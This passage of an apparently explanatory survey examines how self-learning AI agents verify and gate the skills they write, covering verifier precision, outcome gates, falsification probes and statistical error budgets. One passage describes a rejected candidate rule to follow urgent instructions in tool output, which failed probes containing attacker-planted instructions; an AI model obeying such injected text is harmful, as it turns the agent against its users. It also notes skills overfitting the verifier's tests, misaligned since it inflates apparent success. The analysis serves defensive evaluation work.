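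| | Right on the hidden tests | Wrong on the hidden tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the model's tests | 33 | 25 | 58 |
| Failed the model's tests | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Total | 41 | 43 | 84 |

Of the 58 candidates that passed, 33 were right, a precision of $56.9\%$. Of the 41 candidates that were right, 33 passed, a recall of $80.5\%$. The two verdicts agree in 51 of 84 cases ($60.7\%$). The odds ratio is $(33 \times 18)/(25 \times 8) = 2.97$, and an association this strong would be unlikely by chance ($p = 0.035$). Yan and colleagues conclude that the model's tests track correctness closely enough "to gate skill generation on their own".

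That seems too generous. OpenSkill itself uses the last version of a skill whether or not it passes, so the table has to stand in for a gate that would commit only the passes. Such a gate would let through 25 of the 43 wrong candidates. If the agent committed everything, 49% of its library would be right, and with the gate 57% would be. Bayes' rule in its odds form, which the previous section used for the date hypotheses, shows why the improvement is so small:

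$$\underbrace{\frac{33}{25}}_{\text{odds after passing}} = \underbrace{\frac{33/41}{25/43}}_{1.38} \times \underbrace{\frac{41}{43}}_{\text{odds before}}$$

A right candidate is only 1.38 times as likely to pass as a wrong one. For at least nine in ten committed skills to be right, the gate could accept at most 3 of the 43 wrong candidates along with the same 33 right ones.

The hidden tests are strict, since a candidate that failed even one counted as wrong, and a looser standard would raise the verifier's measured precision. Of the 25 wrong candidates that the verifier passed, 12 were near-misses that satisfied about 81% of the hidden tests on average. Counting those as right would lift precision to 78%. However, some of the 18 candidates it rejected may also have been near-misses, so the gate might still not look much better than no gate. Another 11 of the 25 satisfied about half of the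 hidden tests, typically with output that had a valid structure but the wrong contents, such as a well-formed file with incorrect numbers. The last two were entirely wrong.

Of the eight correct candidates that failed, five failed because the verifier's tests didn't run properly and three because the tests were too strict. A developer could fix the broken tests without making the model any better at judging skills.

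More tests would not necessarily help. For 15 of the tasks, Yan and colleagues had Opus 4.6 compare the purpose of each hidden test with the verifier's tests. The verifier had covered 120 of 135 purposes (88.9%) and had typically written more than three times as many tests as the benchmark had. But a test can have the right purpose and still have the wrong expected value. A date test would, for example, if its author also believed that the day comes first.

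On SocialMaze, a set of social-reasoning problems, Opus 4.6 scored 81.6% with no skill. It scored 74.5% with skills it wrote without web search or a verifier, 80.8% with the verifier added, and 82.7% with both web search and the verifier. Adding the verifier alone thus raised the score by 6.3 points, mostly by undoing the harm of the unchecked skills. The 82.7% came from a limit of three repair rounds, and the score fell to 79.9% with a limit of five and 78.0% with ten. Yan and colleagues attribute the decline to skills fitting the verifier's tests too closely. This can happen without the model trying to cheat, which is a separate problem.

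### When checking is easier than doing

People can often recognise a good answer that they could not have produced. Solving a sudoku takes perhaps an hour, but checking the solution takes a minute. The difference between how well a model can check answers and how well it can produce them is called the generation-verification gap, and self-judgement depends on it. If an agent can check skills no better than it can write them, its approval adds little evidence that a skill works.

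The size of the gap depends on what there is to check. In the April export, the rows that the script keeps and the repeated lines that it drops should together add up to the subtotals in the original file. The agent can verify this with simple addition, using subtotals that came from the accounting software. This check is easier than cleaning the file, and it depends very little on what the agent believes about the file.

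Dates are different because checking a conversion means doing it again. To check whether 03/04/2026 has become the right day, the agent must know whether the day or the month comes first, which it also needed to know to convert the date. Likewise, the planet verifier could judge the generator's answer only by working out an answer of its own.

Flagged errors, such as crashes and timeouts, are easy to check for, but they account for a minority of failures. When Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro with curated skills, 110 of 258 trials did not fully pass. Only 17 of those involved a flagged error. In the other 93, the agent finished normally and submitted files that the grader rejected. A check for execution errors alone would have missed about 85% of the failures.

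Researchers studying self-correction met the same difficulty early on. By Liu and colleagues' account, Aman Madaan and others showed in 2023 that a model could improve its writing by criticising and revising it. That same year, Jie Huang and others found that models asked to correct their own reasoning without outside information could become less accurate, and Zhibin Gou and others found that criticism worked better when the model could consult external tools. Voyager's agent, also from 2023, found 3.3 times as many different items in Minecraft as agents without a skill library, but this figure compares whole systems, so it can't show how much of the gain came from GPT-4 approving its own programs.

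Models have improved greatly since then, but the problem remains. Liu and colleagues describe a scheduling task in which the skill's program produced a correct answer, but the agent kept working and replaced it with a wrong one. In 14 tasks, the same skill led to both a complete success and a complete failure with no error recorded. The failed attempt used more steps in 11 of them. This doesn't prove that the extra steps caused the failures, since harder situations may require more steps, but it shows that more work was not a sign of a better result.

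OpenSkill widens the gap by collecting facts from the web. A model can then check its own row count against the published one. Some of the evidence now comes from outside the model, but the criterion is still the model's, because the verifier chooses which facts to look for and how to turn them into tests. The spreadsheet agent could do something similar by looking up which date format the Chicago office uses, but it would first have to recognize that formats may differ between offices.

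### The same model tends to make the same mistakes

CoEvoSkills and OpenSkill both hide the generator's reasoning from the verifier. This guards against one kind of bias, where the verifier is swayed by a plausible argument, but it can't give the verifier knowledge that the model lacks.

Another session of the same model has a good chance of catching a slip, such as a misspelt column name or an off-by-one error, because it is unlikely to make the same slip in the same place. But if the model lacks a piece of knowledge, such as that an American office writes the month first in dates, a new session will probably lack it too. OpenSkill makes a similar distinction. After a failed test, a model classifies the cause as a bug or as missing knowledge, and the system searches the web again only if knowledge is missing.

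In the planet task, the generator's early versions looked for box-shaped dips in the starlight. The verifier, which had not seen the generator's code, chose the same method for its own calculation, so it couldn't expose the method's lack of precision. The method is standard, and an astronomer might have chosen it too. The case shows that separate sessions can make the same mistake without communicating, though a single case can't show how often this happens.

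How much this matters can be worked out for a gate that requires two verifiers to approve a skill. Let $f$ be the probability that one verifier passes a wrong candidate, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two verdicts on wrong candidates. Then

$$P(\text{both pass} \mid \text{wrong}) = f^2 + \rho f(1-f)$$

For OpenSkill's verifier, $f = 25/43 \approx 0.58$. Two such verifiers would both pass a wrong candidate 34% of the time if their mistakes were independent ($\rho = 0$), and 58% of the time if they always made the same mistakes ($\rho = 1$), in which case the second verifier would add nothing. Even full independence would help only modestly. If mistakes on right candidates were also independent, the share of accepted skills that are right would rise from 57% to about 65%, but the share of right candidates rejected would grow from 20% to 35%.

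Yan and colleagues ran one verifier per task, so their data can't show what $\rho$ is for real sessions of one model. Zhang and colleagues didn't try a verifier from a different company's model, which might make different mistakes. Still, the formula shows why several approvals from the same model shouldn't count as independent opinions. The agent could have ten new sessions check whether the dates in its April output look consistent, and all ten might approve them for the same reason.

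They would also be right in this case, since the April dates are correct. SkillsBench, CoEvoSkills, reSolve and OpenSkill all judge a skill on the task the model wrote it for, even when they use hidden tests. So even a perfect verifier would pass `clean_expense_export`, because the skill would never be tested on a file from Chicago.

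## Testing a candidate on tasks the agent did not choose

An *outcome gate* admits a candidate skill to the library only if the agent does better on held-out tasks with the skill than without it. For `clean_expense_export`, those tasks would use files from other offices.

### How an outcome gate works

1. The tester sets aside tasks with a fixed grader. The agent sees neither the tasks nor the correct answers.
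2. The agent attempts each task with its current library.
3. The same agent attempts the same tasks with the candidate added and nothing else changed.
4. The tester counts the repaired failures (tasks the agent solves only with the candidate) and the new regressions (tasks it solves only without the candidate).
5. The gate commits the candidate if the repairs sufficiently outweigh the regressions, and rejects it if they don't. If the regressions share a cause that a narrower skill could avoid, the agent revises the candidate.
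6. A revised candidate faces fresh tasks, because the agent may have fitted the revision to the old ones.

Let $y_i^0$ be 1 if the agent solves task $i$ without the candidate and 0 if it fails, and let $y_i^+$ be the same with the candidate. Over $n$ tasks, with $R$ repairs and $B$ regressions, the net effect is

$$N = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i^{+}-y_i^{0}\right) = \frac{R-B}{n}$$

Suppose the accountants have ten corrected exports from other offices. These results are invented, but they show how the count works.

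| Held-out exports | Solved without the skill | Solved with the skill | Repaired | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds, Madrid, Paris, Sydney | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Delhi, Dublin, Rome | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Chicago, New York | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Toronto | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 4 | 2 |

The net effect is $(4-2)/10 = 0.2$. Success rises from 50% to 70%, so a gate that uses only the average would commit the skill. It would give the same score to a skill that repaired two files and broke none, though that skill would be much better for the accounts. Somebody will probably notice if the agent leaves subtotals in a file, but a wrong date can go unnoticed for months.

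A company can allow for this by counting each regression as $\lambda$ repairs, which gives $(R-\lambda B)/n$. Here the score is zero when $\lambda = 2$. If one file with wrong dates does the company more harm than two untidy files, it should not commit the script unchanged. Revising the script looks more promising than rejecting it, since both regressions are in files from American offices. A version that first checks which office sent the file might keep all four repairs and avoid both regressions.

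Agents don't behave identically on every run, so each comparison needs repeating. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, tested a skill that an agent had learned by trading in a simulated market. They compared 50 matched pairs of runs, one with the skill and one without it in each pair. In a new market similar to those the agent had learned from, the skill raised the average score but lowered the result in 7 pairs. In a market with changed conditions, it lowered the result in 45. A gate that ran each task once could easily have misjudged the skill in the similar market, and more runs there would not have revealed the problem under changed conditions.

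### What different gates would accept

Some systems check only that a skill runs as intended. Agent Skill Induction, a system for web agents, writes skills as programs and verifies each one by running it before the agent can use it as an action. SkillWeaver, also for web agents, has the agent propose, practise, verify and then refine each skill. According to Li, removing the practice and verification steps made SkillWeaver's agent perform worse on the hardest web tasks than an agent with no skill library.

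Execution checks catch skills that crash, but they would pass the expense script. In *SKILLFOUNDRY*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built skills from scientific software and documentation and gave them to a coding agent on six datasets. The agent's code ran successfully every time, with or without the skills, but its average accuracy rose from 61% to 67% with them. An execution check could not have detected that improvement, or an equally large loss.

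SkillOpt makes limited edits to a skill document and accepts an edit only if it raises the score on validation tasks. On the ten exports, this rule would accept the expense script because the average rises from 50% to 70%.

EvoSkill also uses held-out performance but keeps a Pareto front, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on every measure. By Li's account, this avoids the redundant and conflicting skills that accumulate when a system accepts every apparent improvement. Li credits EvoSkill with gains of 7.3 and 12.1 percentage points on two question-answering benchmarks, OfficeQA and SealQA. These figures are for the whole system, so the gate may not account for all of the gain. Piao and colleagues found that EvoSkill gained much less on new spreadsheet tasks.

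SkillGen selects candidates by what Li calls their net interventional effect, the idea behind the with-and-without comparison above. Harm to tasks the agent could already do counts against the skill. However, a net effect can still hide regressions if the skill fixes more tasks than it breaks.

SkillBoost adds limits on regressions. In Lin and colleagues' implementation, a candidate must raise the average, and fewer than 25% of the validation cases may get worse. The expense script would meet both conditions, since it breaks only two files out of ten. SkillBoost also limits losses within groups of cases. If the tester had grouped the files by country, the script would fail, because the American offices go from two correct files to none. But the tester would have to suspect that country mattered to group them that way.

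### Some verification usually beats none

Li's survey concludes that skill libraries with a real check before a skill is kept usually outperform those that accept whatever the agent proposes. It grades the evidence for this conclusion A/B. An A requires several controlled ablations (experiments that remove one component at a time) or one clean ablation with independent support, while a B requires one controlled study or a strong benchmark or deployment measurement.

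The grade seems a little generous. Li's main example is the CoEvoSkills experiment that removed the surrogate verifier but kept the hidden tests, so it shows that detailed feedback helps an agent repair a skill, not that a gate keeps bad skills out. The SkillWeaver result is more relevant, but that experiment removed both practice and verification, so the absence of either could explain the loss.

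Li adds that the pattern supports some verification over none, but not the idea that more is always better. Strict gates can also remove skills for rare cases. A script for year-end exports might be excellent, but if none of the ten test files includes a year-end export, its measured net effect is zero and the gate rejects it. Li also makes an exception for libraries that store past episodes, where the check is more about whether a memory is relevant than whether it is correct.

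Lin and colleagues' comparison of five methods shows that a gate does not guarantee that skills will transfer. Their benchmark, EvoPathBench, tests an agent at six points during learning instead of only at the end. At each point, the researchers freeze the skill and try it in simulated markets that the agent never learns from. A score of zero means the agent performs the same as one that retains nothing between tasks.

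| Method | Performance test before a commit | Similar new markets | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillBoost | Average must rise, with limited regressions | +1.597 | +0.537 |
| SkillOpt | Average must rise | +0.763 | −0.273 |
| Trace2Skill | None | +0.822 | +0.293 |
| SkillGrad | None | +0.555 | −0.383 |
| SkillX | None | +0.252 | −0.091 |

SkillBoost did best, but SkillOpt did worse than an agent with no skill once conditions changed. Trace2Skill still helped, even though it has no performance test. The methods differ in many ways besides their gates, but the source of the test cases is a plausible explanation. In this benchmark, SkillOpt and SkillBoost validated candidates on cases derived from markets the agent had already experienced. This is like testing the expense script on more London files.

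SkillOpt also shows that when a gate checks only the average, declines on some tasks can be larger. Lin and colleagues measured how an agent's performance on one kind of market changed after it had learned from other kinds. Performance declined in 20.8% of cases with SkillOpt, slightly fewer than the 23.6% for an agent that retained nothing, whose scores varied by chance. But SkillOpt's declines averaged 5.6, compared with 3.1 for that agent. SkillBoost, which limits regressions, had an average decline of 3.4.

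### Skill∞: good skills without a human author

An agent can write very good skills when the grader is fixed. In *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an agent reads records of failed attempts, proposes one or two revisions, tries them and sees their scores. A reviewer in a separate session then examines each candidate and rejects any that makes no substantive change, that the agent never loads, or that is unusable as written. The agent chooses among the rest and may try up to four candidates for each task. The instructions for this process are also a skill, which the agent had previously improved by the same method.

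The researchers tested the resulting skills on 83 SkillsBench tasks, running each task five times with GPT-6 Luna in Codex CLI.

| Skills available | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Skill∞ | 60.7% |
| Human-curated | 56.4% |
| Skill∞ with its original, unimproved instructions | 55.9% |
| None | 45.5% |
| Self-written and unchecked | 42.9% |

The unchecked skills lowered the score, as they had in SkillsBench's own experiments. The same model did much better when it could test its skills against a grader and revise them. The 17.8-point difference between Skill∞ and the unchecked skills is not due to the gate alone, because Skill∞ also puts far more effort into diagnosis and revision.

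Most of Skill∞'s overall lead over human-curated skills comes from the five mathematics tasks, where it scored 92% against their 40%. Without those tasks, the lead would shrink from 4.3 points to about 1.3. The human-curated skills did better in cybersecurity (68.6% against 51.4%), natural science (67.1% against 57.1%) and finance (37.8% against 26.7%). In finance, Skill∞ also did slightly worse than the agent with no skill.

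People wrote none of the Skill∞ skills, but they supplied the tasks and the grading programs. Tao and colleagues let the agent rewrite its own procedure but not the grader. This is strong evidence that external validation does not need a person to approve each skill. It is weaker evidence about fully external gates, because the agent sees the scores and then decides which reviewed candidate to keep. It may keep the old version if it doubts that a revision caused a gain, or build on a revision whose score hasn't improved.

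This discretion can help if the agent uses the evidence well. Tao and colleagues attribute the rise from 55.9% to 60.7% to a stricter standard that the agent wrote into its own instructions. Previously, a revised skill only had to mention a fault for the agent to count it as fixed. Under the new standard, an attempt had to show progress on that fault.

### Safer mainly because it accepts less

A gate can err by accepting a candidate that brings no improvement or does harm (a *false acceptance*), or by rejecting one that would have helped (a *missed improvement*). A gate that rejects everything makes no false acceptances, so a low rate of harm doesn't by itself show that a gate is good.

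Lin and colleagues measured both kinds of mistake. At each update, an agent proposed several versions of its trading skill. Under open acceptance, the system kept a candidate without requiring it to pass a performance test. With safeguards, the system kept the old skill unless a candidate improved the validation score and stayed within limits on regressions. The researchers then tested every candidate, including the rejected ones, in markets not used in the selection.

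| Measure | Open acceptance | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between validation and held-out results | 56.9% | 55.8% |
| Accepted updates that improved held-out performance (precision) | 9.3% | 29.5% |
| Beneficial candidates that the system selected (recall) | 52.9% | 41.9% |
| Share of the possible gain that the system captured | 69.0% | 47.2% |
| Harmful updates accepted | 12.4% | 6.2% |
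| Improvements missed | 0.0% | 16.5% |

Safeguards roughly tripled precision and halved harmful updates, but about seven in ten accepted updates still did not improve held-out performance. Validation results predicted held-out results no better than before, and the commit rate fell by 61 percentage points. Rejecting candidates at random would also let fewer harmful ones through. Lin and colleagues conclude that the safeguards made learning more stable mainly by accepting fewer updates, not by identifying better ones.

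The safeguards were still worthwhile in this experiment. They raised the final score by 0.37 in similar markets and by 1.42 under changed conditions, and they reduced the loss of earlier abilities. When most proposals are useless or harmful, a cautious gate can help even if it doesn't distinguish good proposals from bad ones very well. Missed improvements would matter more where good proposals are more common.

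Giving the system more candidates did not solve the problem. When the agent proposed four versions instead of one, the best version was better, but the system missed more of the available gain, and the final score under changed conditions fell by 1.46. A larger pool contains more good skills, but it also makes it more likely that a poor skill will look good by luck.

One of SkillBoost's decisions shows how a gate can miss an improvement. The agent had learned to trade in a market where other traders reacted to recent orders, and then the rule governing the market changed. SkillBoost tested the proposed skills on earlier tasks under the old rule (three, judging from the figures) and on a new task under the new rule.

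| Candidate | Average change on earlier tasks | Change on the new task | Average change on all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.680 | +3.380 | +0.335 |
| B | −2.936 | +12.141 | +0.833 |
| C | +5.292 | −8.924 | +1.738 |

SkillBoost rejected all three, although each raised the overall average, because each did worse on one of the four tasks, which reaches the 25% regression limit. A fourth candidate changed no scores, so it failed too. Without the regression limit, the gate would have selected C, the worst candidate for the new market. A gate that used only the two most recent tasks would have selected B.

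Old tasks are useful for detecting damage only while their answers are still correct. If the Chicago office switched to writing the day first in dates, a skill that handled the new files correctly would fail the archived ones. The grader would count this as a regression, and someone would have to recognise that the test was outdated.

All these results come from simulated trading, where luck affects the score and the right strategy can change. Scores should be less noisy when a grader compares a spreadsheet with a corrected copy, so the experiment's percentages may not carry over to other work. The experiment still gives good reason to measure missed improvements as well as harm.

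### Trying to make the skill fail

A gate can also choose tests that are likely to expose a candidate's weaknesses. *When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that treats each candidate as a hypothesis, which must specify when it applies, what the agent should do differently, what result to expect, and which verifier will check that result. The system applies the change temporarily and tries to make it fail.

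The method uses eight tasks on which the candidate ought to help and sixteen archived tasks that the agent can already solve. It adds sixteen falsification probes, which are tests chosen because they could expose an overly broad rule. The probes come from four groups, illustrated here with the expense script:

- *Boundary cases* only just meet or miss the stated condition, such as a file that mixes expense claims with supplier invoices.
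- *Cases outside the stated conditions* resemble the original task but should not trigger the skill, such as a payroll export.
- *Regression cases* are similar tasks that the agent already handles, such as the Chicago file.
- *Decoys* look like the original task but need different treatment, such as a budget in the same layout whose subtotals the agent must keep.

Let $\widehat{G}$ be the average gain on the eight target tasks, $\widehat{P}_{\text{fail}}$ the share of falsification probes that the candidate fails, and $\widehat{D}_{\text{reg}}$ the average loss on the archived tasks. The default rule is to commit only if

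$$\widehat{G}\ge 0.03,\qquad \widehat{P}_{\text{fail}}\le 0.05,\qquad \widehat{D}_{\text{reg}}\le 0.01$$

The middle condition is stricter than it looks. One failure in sixteen is 6.25%, so a candidate has to survive every falsification probe.

If a candidate is useful but fails in a recognisable set of cases, the system narrows the candidate's stated conditions once and tests it again. One agent had learned to edit an existing calendar event whenever a request mentioned "reschedule". The rule produced a 10.4% gain on target tasks but failed 3 of the 16 probes, including requests to cancel an event or create a second one. The revised rule applied only if exactly one event matched and the user explicitly asked to change its time. The gain fell to 7.6%, but the rule passed all 16 probes.

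Another candidate was a rule to follow urgent instructions in tool output. With this rule, the agent completed several target tasks faster but failed 5 of the 16 probes, some of which contained hidden instructions from an attacker. No narrower condition cleanly separated the safe cases from the dangerous ones, so the system rejected the rule. The system caught the danger only because the probes included attacks. Judged by ordinary task scores, the rule would have looked like an improvement.

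In one run, the system committed 104 of 380 candidates. Another 101 had enough gain on the target tasks but failed the other conditions, so a gate based on gain alone would have roughly doubled the number of commits. On average, those 101 candidates failed 22.8% of their falsification probes.

Tang and colleagues also removed parts of the gate to see what each contributed. WebArena, in the last column, is a benchmark of tasks on websites.

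| Gate | Harmful share of committed updates | WebArena success |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.6% | 39.8% |
| Without falsification probes | 10.6% | 37.4% |
| Without archived tasks | 8.1% | 38.2% |
| With a language model as judge | 9.4% | 36.7% |

The comparison with the language-model judge bears most directly on whether an agent needs outside validation. When a model's judgement replaced the evidence from executable graders, the share of harmful commits more than doubled and task success fell. But Tang and colleagues identified harmful updates using further probes of their own, so the method might do less well on kinds of harm they did not anticipate.

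Targeted probes also found bad updates sooner than random ones, exposing roughly twice as many when about eight probes were allowed. The advantage was larger when the researchers weighted each bad update by the damage it would do. Boundary cases alone and regression cases alone also beat random probes at first, but each eventually found fewer bad updates than the full mixture. Tang and colleagues report this comparison as a graph, without exact counts for each method.

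Sixteen clean results still leave a good deal of uncertainty. If the probes were a random sample of similar cases, the true failure rate could be as high as

$$1-0.05^{1/16}\approx 17\%$$

at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate was below 5%, a candidate would need to survive 59 probes without a failure. Tang and colleagues do prove a guarantee for their method, but it requires confidence limits of this kind and fresh probes for the final decision. The default gate uses the raw failure rate.

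The gate is also not fully independent of the model that proposes a candidate, because that model names the verifier and states the conditions that help determine the probes. Language models also write some of the probes, although the system keeps only those that a verifier can score reliably. In the experiments, benchmark graders and other executable checks supplied the verdicts. The same procedure would offer much less protection if an agent could choose a weak verifier for its own skill.

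### When there are no held-out tasks or graders

Tao and colleagues limit their method to fields where automatic graders can score the work reliably. Tang and colleagues exclude from their gate any task that a verifier can't score consistently. A skill can therefore pass without being tested on the parts of a job that are hardest to grade.

The quality of the grader also seems to matter a lot. Tang and colleagues compared several benchmarks and found that the rate of harmful updates ranged from 1.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with exact answers, to 13.1% on LoCoMo, which tests memory over long conversations. They attribute the lower rates in mathematics and coding to clearer checks, though the tasks also differ in other ways.

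When real data or equipment is unavailable, a system can create substitutes. Shen and colleagues ran all 286 skills in their scientific library on synthetic data, using a computing cluster for skills that needed one. These tests checked that a skill accepted the right inputs and gave the same output each time. Shen and colleagues treat this as a screening step, not as evidence of usefulness, which they measured separately. The finance agent could likewise generate artificial exports, but it would probably build its own day-first assumption into them.

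A company may already have better material in the exports its accountants correct in the course of their work. Each corrected file can become a held-out task if the agent has never had access to it. The files have to include some from offices that do things differently, and someone has to check that the old corrections still follow current rules. Running the tests also costs money. Tang and colleagues' defaults require forty tests for each candidate, each run once with the skill and once without it.

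No grader can test the rule for repeated taxi fares until someone decides what the rule should be. Meanwhile, the agent can keep this part of the script as a draft and commit the rest for London exports only.

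## Why a gate used many times lets bad skills through

An agent that learns from its work may propose a new or revised skill every day, so the same gate makes hundreds of decisions. A small chance of error in each decision becomes a large chance of at least one error over the whole run.

### Fifty useless candidates

Suppose an agent solves half its tasks with its current library, the incumbent, and a candidate skill makes no difference. The tester runs each version on 20 fresh tasks of its own and commits the candidate if it solves more than the incumbent. Let $X$ be the number of tasks solved with the candidate and $Y$ the number solved without it. Then

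$$P(X=Y)=\binom{40}{20}2^{-40}\approx 0.125,\qquad P(X>Y)=\frac{1-0.125}{2}\approx 0.44$$

The gate passes a useless candidate 44% of the time, so it would let through about 22 of 50 useless candidates. A candidate that lowers the true success rate from 50% to 45% still passes nearly a third of the time.

The tester could instead require a lead of five tasks:

$$P(X-Y\ge 5)=\sum_{k=25}^{40}\binom{40}{k}2^{-40}\approx 0.077$$

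This cuts the error rate to about 8%, but the chance of at least one false acceptance in 50 proposals is still $1-(1-0.077)^{50}\approx 98\%$.

To hold that chance to 5%, the tester can run each of the 50 tests at a level of $0.05/50=0.001$, since the chance of any error is at most the sum of the separate chances. A test this strict needs many more tasks to recognise a real improvement. The number for each version is roughly

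$$n\approx\frac{(z_{1-\alpha}+z_{\text{power}})^2\,[p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

Here $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the true success rates without and with the candidate, $\alpha$ is the chance of a false acceptance that the tester allows, and the $z$ values come from the normal distribution. Suppose a candidate raises success from 50% to 60%, and the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting this. With $\alpha$ at 5%, a single test needs $(1.645+0.842)^2\times 0.49/0.01\approx 300$ tasks for each version. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.1% raises the first $z$ value to 3.090 and the number of tasks to about 760 for each version. Fifty such tests, each with fresh tasks, would use about 76,000 tasks, far more than the accountants' ten corrected exports.

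Running both versions on the same tasks reduces the noise, because neither version can get an easier set. Only the repaired and broken tasks then count as evidence. If a candidate is useless, each of these tasks is equally likely to have been repaired or broken. The expense script repaired four exports and broke two, and a useless candidate would do at least that well 34% of the time. If the revised script repaired four and broke none, chance alone would produce that result 6.25% of the time ($2^{-4}$), so even this version would fail a 5% test. At the 0.1% level, a candidate must repair at least ten tasks even if it breaks none, and the agent had only five failures to repair.

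In *SAGE*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) added a paired test of this kind to SkillOpt, which otherwise accepts any edit that raises the average. Their gate, also called SAGE, can give a regression more weight than a repair, and it limits the share of solved tasks that an edit may break. They compared the two gates on five benchmarks with four models, using the same proposer and budget for both. On OfficeQA with DeepSeek-V4, edits accepted by SkillOpt's original gate broke 42.8% of the tasks that the skill already solved, while edits accepted by SAGE broke none. SAGE had a lower regression rate in 19 of the 20 combinations of benchmark and model and tied in the other.

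SAGE's final scores were also 8.7 points higher on average. The paired comparison without the significance test accounted for 6.2 of those points, so tracking what an edit breaks helped more than demanding statistical confidence. SAGE's test controls the error for only one comparison. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they reuse the validation set across edits, so the test does not control the error over the whole run.

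### When every candidate faces the same tasks

Reusing a gate causes trouble even if the agent never sees the tasks. Suppose 50 useless candidates each have a true success rate of 50%, and the tester scores each one out of 20. The best score will average about 15, or 75%. Statisticians call this inflation the optimizer's curse. If the gate keeps 15 as the score to beat, a later skill with a true success rate of 60% will beat it only about 5% of the time. Accepting a lucky candidate can therefore put a useless skill in the library and also block real improvements.

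The gate's decisions also give the agent information about the particular tasks in the set. Suppose the tester wants all $M$ measured success rates to be within $\varepsilon$ of their true values with probability $1-\delta$. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, it is enough to have

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, 380 tasks are enough if the agent writes all 50 candidates before the gate tests any of them ($M=50$). If it instead writes each candidate after learning whether the gate accepted the last one, the run can follow about $2^{50}$ paths, and a guarantee that covers every candidate on every path needs about 1,900 tasks. An agent that also sees scores or error messages could follow many more paths. This is a worst-case calculation, and an agent that makes little use of the feedback will overfit less.

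*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured the effect on small language models that edited their own prompts. The "accept if better" rule tested every edit in a run on the same 40 mathematics problems, and the experiment later checked the accepted edits on a separate set of 120. When no large improvement was available, the rule accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of them brought no improvement on the separate set. The smallest model's accuracy fell by 4.9 points, while the largest model had no overall loss. The experiment tested prompts instead of skills and used only three runs per model, but the rule clearly kept accepting edits that had scored better by chance.

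A larger validation set only postpones the problem if the run has no end, as ZayxShawn points out. Fresh tasks for every decision would solve it, but an agent rarely has enough tasks with known answers.

### From proof to a limited error budget

One way to avoid accumulating errors is to require certainty for every change. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of itself. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes it as making a change only after formally proving that the change is more useful than carrying on as before. Carrying on includes searching for other proofs, so the proof must also show that changing now is better than waiting.

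Fifty proved changes are as safe as one if the proofs start from true assumptions. For the expense script, those assumptions would have to include which offices write the day first in dates, and the agent doesn't know that. The Gödel machine can reason with probabilities, so uncertainty doesn't rule it out. In practice, it is hard to build a good enough model of the world and find a proof within it.

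The Statistical Gödel Machine replaces the proof with a statistical test and limits the total risk of error. It works as follows:

1. The agent proposes a change and may first try it on development tasks.
2. The system freezes the candidate, the incumbent, the scoring rule and the test.
3. It reserves part of the error budget before seeing any result from the test.
4. It compares the two versions on newly drawn tasks and commits the candidate only if the evidence is strong enough for the reserved level.
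5. It records that part of the budget as spent, even if the candidate fails.

Let $\delta$ be the accepted chance of at least one false acceptance over the whole run, and $\alpha_k$ the level of the $k$th test. One suitable schedule is

$$\alpha_k=\frac{\delta}{k(k+1)},\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\alpha_k=\delta$$

With $\delta=5\%$, the levels are 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.045% for the tenth. The chance of any false acceptance is at most the sum of the $\alpha_k$, so it stays below 5% however many candidates the agent proposes, and that number doesn't have to be fixed in advance. The tests don't have to be independent, but each must be valid given everything that happened before it. If the objective also stays the same and the system installs exactly the version it tested, then with probability at least 95% every accepted change is a real improvement.

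Wu and colleagues also show that a system can reuse a fixed pool of tasks, but it must freeze each candidate before drawing a new random sample from the pool, with replacement. The test is then valid for performance on that pool, even if some tasks have appeared before, but not for performance on tasks outside it. If the agent gradually fits its skill to an archive of corrected exports, the skill may really improve on the archive and still fail on next year's files.

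In a demonstration with an image classifier, one change raised accuracy by 11.7 points on development images and 11.9 points on 25,000 random draws from the confirmation pool, so the system committed it. A second change gained 0.43 points in development, but on new draws it gained 401 correct answers and lost 405, and the system kept the old version. Two attempts are too few to measure the long-run error rate. In an earlier run of 40 proposals, the system adopted two changes, but Wu and colleagues now call that run exploratory because it does not by itself establish that the tests were valid.

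### What the error budget costs

Wu and colleagues also ran simulations in which they knew the true effect of each change. One task was to choose settings for a program that calculates integrals. When the system accepted any change that looked better on eight trial problems, 76.5% of 2,000 runs contained a false acceptance, and each of those runs included a harmful change. With the error budget, no run contained a false acceptance, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%. The error budget required about nine times as many evaluations. An ordinary test of each change at the 5% level also made no false acceptances, used slightly fewer evaluations and reached the same success rate to within 0.02 points. With a stricter definition of a correct answer, even the simple rule made no errors, so the extra testing had no benefit.

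The budget did worse in a simulation where most real improvements were small.

| Measure, over 2,000 runs | Each test at 5% | Shared 5% budget |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with any false acceptance | 3.95% | 0.15% |
| Runs with a harmful change | 0.05% | 0% |
| Useful changes accepted per run | 1.30 | 0.32 |
| Final gain in performance | 0.121 | 0.031 |

Nearly all the extra false acceptances under the 5% rule were changes with no effect, and only one run in 2,000 included a harmful one. Using the budget to avoid these mostly harmless errors meant losing three quarters of the useful changes, though only about 6% when larger improvements were available. A company that can easily remove useless skills may reasonably prefer the 5% rule, while a strict budget makes more sense if one bad commit could do serious damage.

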